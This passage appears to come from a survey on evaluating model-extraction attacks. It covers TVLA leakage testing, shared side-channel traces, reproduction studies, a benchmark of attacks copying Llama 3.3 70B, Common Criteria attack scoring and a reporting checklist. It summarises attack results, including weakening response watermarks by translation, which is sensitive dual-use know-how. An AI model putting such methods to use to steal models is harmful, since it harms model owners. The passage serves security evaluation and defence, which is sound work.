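Cryptographers also have standard ways to test a device without carrying out a complete attack. The best known is Test Vector Leakage Assessment (TVLA), which Goodwill, Jun and colleagues proposed at a 2011 workshop in *A testing methodology for side-channel resistance validation*. The tester records two groups of traces, often one with a fixed input and one with random inputs, and compares their averages at each moment using Welch's t-test:

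t = (x̄₁ − x̄₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here x̄ is a group's average signal, s is its standard deviation, and n is its number of traces. A t value above 4.5 or below −4.5 counts as evidence of a leak.

The result depends on the number of traces. Suppose the averages differ by one hundredth of the noise's standard deviation. With 100,000 traces in each group, t is about 2.2 and the device passes, but with 500,000 in each group, t is 5 and the same device fails. The value of t is therefore a poor measure of how badly a device leaks unless everyone uses the same number of traces.

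A failed test also doesn't mean that an attacker can use the leak. Rambus, which now owns the method, separates two kinds of test in its specification *TVLA DTR with AES* (2015). General tests look for any dependence on the data or the key, while specific tests check values that an attacker could exploit. According to Rambus, only a failed specific test indicates directly exploitable leakage. Passing doesn't guarantee security either. Goodwill and colleagues themselves write that no standardised test can ensure resistance to all attacks. In *How (not) to Use Welch's T-test in Side-Channel Security Evaluations*, Standaert (2017) objects to treating TVLA as a pass-fail test of whether an implementation is safe, because it can give both false alarms and false reassurance.

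For neural networks, the usual comparison of fixed and random inputs can be especially misleading. It may detect only that the signal depends on the input, which an attacker who wants the weights already knows. A more relevant test varies a weight and keeps the inputs the same. The profiling step of *BarraCUDA* in section three included such a test, but recovering the weight still required a separate attack.

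The noise-free simulations in section nine are an even clearer example of leakage without full extraction. The leakage was about as strong as possible, yet the attacker still did not recover all the weights of the main classifier. TVLA is useful for finding leaks and checking whether a defence has removed them, but it can't replace an attack in a comparison of attacks. The international standard for this kind of testing, ISO/IEC 17825 (2024), covers cryptographic modules, not neural networks.

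### Shared traces

Cryptographers can also compare methods on the same recordings. ASCAD, a public collection from France's cybersecurity agency, contains traces of a masked AES implementation on an 8-bit chip. The original version has 50,000 traces for profiling and 10,000 for the attack. Two teams that use it analyze traces from the same device and probe, with the same noise, so any difference in their results comes from the analysis.

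There appears to be no widely used equivalent for neural networks. Research groups record their own traces, usually for one model on one device. One of the larger recent collections, from *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026), was made to attack language models that run on small local devices. It has 120,750 electromagnetic traces, 2,415 for each of 50 sensitive words that the model generated, such as "cancer" and "depression". These traces all used the same prompt template, and a second collection used 17 versions of it. Recordings like these suit comparisons of attacks that recognise a model's output, but they would not help much with attacks on weights, which need known inputs and many different partial sums.

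A useful collection for weight extraction would need a trained network, realistic inputs and recordings of the deeper layers, for the reasons in section nine. It should also include recordings from a second device of the same model, to test whether a profile transfers. It would still not suit the method by Coqueret and colleagues, which chooses each input according to the previous result and so needs a live device or an accurate simulator instead of a fixed set of recordings.

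### Rerunning published attacks

Research on query attacks has made more progress with shared software. Liang and colleagues built an open platform called MEBench and used it to retest earlier claims on commercial services. Choosing the most informative queries helped only slightly and sometimes made the copy worse, although earlier work had found that it saved many queries. Copying the original's architecture also mattered less than earlier work had suggested. These services have changed since 2023, but the experiment shows that a method's advantage can shrink outside the conditions in which its inventors tested it.

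In *SoK: All You Need to Know About On-Device ML Model Extraction*, Nayan, Guo and colleagues (2024) tried to rerun published attacks on models inside phones and other devices. If the code needed repair, two graduate students in cybersecurity had up to a week to reproduce the published results. The table counts the surveyed attacks. Its first row contains mostly side-channel attacks, including the cache and electromagnetic attacks from earlier sections, but also some attacks that intercept data directly or inject faults.

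| Type of attack | Surveyed | Code available | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side channels and data moving inside the device | 14 | 3 | 2 |
| App files, memory and queries | 11 | 7 | 6 |

The main obstacle to reproducing side-channel attacks was the lack of code. A failure to reproduce an attack is only weak evidence against it, because the usual causes were missing components, dead links, and old software or hardware. Projects more than five years old were the hardest to run.

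Nayan and colleagues then tried the attacks on about 3,000 distinct models taken from Android apps. DeepSniffer, which infers a network's layers from memory traffic, reproduced its published results on its own test models but failed on the app models because the log files were incompatible. They could not run DeepSteal, the fault attack from section seven, on the app models because it supported only four outdated hardware designs. For ML-Doctor, a set of query attacks, they found only eight models in the right format, and none would load. These results are better evidence of how narrowly research code works than of how safe the models in those apps are.

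A tool that simply unpacks an app recovered 33.8% of the distinct models, because their files had no protection. Any comparison for a real product should include the simplest attack available, since an owner who ships an unencrypted model file gains little from defending the chip against probes.

### Language models under matched conditions

Liu and colleagues designed their October 2026 benchmark to separate the effect of the attack method from the conditions it runs under. All six attacks copied Llama 3.3 70B, starting from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Each had 1,000 queries and saw only text. Four attacks drew their queries from a common pool, while the other two built their own because constructing queries is part of their method.

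| Attack | How it trains the copy | Average accuracy on six tests | Similarity to the original's responses | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | On the original's responses | 61.10% | 0.337 | 0.124 |
| SODA | To prefer the original's responses to its own | 61.12% | 0.338 | 0.122 |
| Model Leeching | On answers taken out of the responses | 61.05% | 0.073 | 0.055 |
| QEDKS | On responses to generated and follow-up questions | 59.10% | 0.349 | 0.119 |
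| LoRD | By comparing responses with its own attempts over several rounds | 57.41% | 0.289 | 0.188 |
| GAD | Against a second model that judges its responses | 55.80% | 0.148 | 0.563 |

Higher accuracy and similarity are better, as is lower repetition. By the definition above, SODA, QEDKS and Model Leeching are undominated. SODA dominates SeqKD by only 0.02 percentage points in accuracy and by 0.001 and 0.002 on the other measures. Differences that small could easily come from chance, so it would be a mistake to discard SeqKD, the simplest of the six. LoRD and GAD are clearly worse than SODA on all three measures, despite their more elaborate training methods.

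The starting model could already answer many such questions, so a reader would also need its pre-attack score to find out how much the queries added.

Liu and colleagues also ran four of the attacks with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 queries. More queries didn't always help. Model Leeching became less accurate, most sharply between 1,000 and 10,000 queries. SeqKD kept its accuracy, but its responses became much less like the original model's. Comparing attacks at only one number of queries would not show these declines, and neither would a formula in which success always rises with the number of queries.

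The ranking also depends on the defence. Two detectors of suspicious queries recognised QEDKS but had trouble telling SeqKD's questions from ordinary use. Attackers can also adapt to a defence. Some defences put a hidden statistical mark in the responses so that the owner can later recognise a copy of the model. Translating the responses into French and back weakened one such mark, but it also reduced the copy's accuracy from 58.1% to 48.6%. Measuring only whether the mark survived would have exaggerated the attacker's success.

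### The case for a single score

An owner can't fix everything at once, so they have to decide which attack to deal with first. Certifiers need a threshold for passing or failing a product. Common Criteria, an international framework for evaluating product security, uses a points system for this purpose. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, publishes the version for smart cards in *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025).

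Evaluators score an attack on the time, expertise, inside knowledge, number of devices, equipment and special test samples it requires. They score developing the attack (identification) and repeating it on another device (exploitation) separately, then add the two scores. A higher total means a harder attack. A product is rated by its easiest attack: it resists attackers with basic potential for a score of 16 to 20, enhanced-basic for 21 to 24, moderate for 25 to 30, and high for 31 or more.

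Here are two invented attacks on a camera whose model has different weights for each customer. Both use public information, fewer than ten cameras and no special samples, none of which adds points. The first number in each sum is for identification and the second for exploitation.

| Factor | Attack X | Attack Y |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Over a month, then under a week: 5 + 4 | Over a month each time: 5 + 8 |
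| Expertise | Expert, then proficient: 5 + 2 | Expert, then proficient: 5 + 2 |
| Equipment | €10,000 to €200,000: 3 + 4 | Up to €10,000: 1 + 2 |
| Total | 13 + 10 = 23 | 11 + 12 = 23 |

Both attacks score 23. But if the owner replaces the model every month, Y gives the attacker an outdated copy, while X still works. Adding the points requires weighing equipment against time, and this scheme lets a cheaper class of equipment exactly offset several extra weeks. That weighting may be reasonable on average for smart cards, but it is wrong for this owner.

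The scheme deals well with some problems that research papers neglect. If an attack needs profiling on a special sample, evaluators estimate its score with and without the sample and normally take the lower score. They also have to consider whether the attacker could learn from a similar product on the open market. For neural networks, a development board with the same chip could be such a product.

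Under another ENISA rule, an attack gets no exploitation points if developing it already reveals a master key that all the products share. Identical weights in every camera would be much like such a key. If developing the attacks had already recovered the full model, X's score would fall to 13 and Y's to 11, both below the lowest rated level.

The scheme has no entry for partial success, such as a copy with 93% fidelity. Evaluators who recover part of a secret may estimate the effort of a complete attack if they can show that the rest is realistically within reach. This is often reasonable for a cryptographic key, but the results in section nine make it risky to extrapolate from the first layer of a network to the last.

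Ranking attacks with different goals together is even harder to justify. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday decline to do this in their survey, because 93% fidelity for a copied model and a similar figure for identifying people in the training data measure different harms.

A single score is therefore defensible for one owner with a known product, a stated goal and published scoring weights. The owner should also check whether reasonable changes to those weights alter the ranking. A single score is a poor way to rank attacks across the research literature, because readers have different products and face different attackers. They need each attack's requirements reported separately, so that they can calculate their own scores.

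### A reporting checklist

Several of these items follow recommendations by Oliynyk and colleagues for query attacks, extended here to side channels.

- **Threat model:** all ten fields from section two, plus any help that a real attacker would lack.
- **Target:** the training data, the original's accuracy, the number format, the software version, the chip and the batch size.
- **Scope:** which layers and weights the attack tried to recover, and which values it took as known.
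- **Success:** the measure, the test inputs and the score of the same attacker without the side-channel signal.
- **Cost:** success at several levels of cost, with one-off costs separate from costs per victim.
- **Variation:** the spread of results over repeated runs, other trained models and, for profiled attacks, other devices.
- **Assumptions:** the result after removing each advantage in turn.
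- **Failed runs:** how many there were, what they cost and where they failed, including abandoned layers and probe positions.
- **Defended targets:** the result against a suitable defence, before and after the attacker adapts to it, and what the defence costs the owner.
- **Materials:** the code, model and traces, or the reason for withholding them, and whether the researchers warned the manufacturer.
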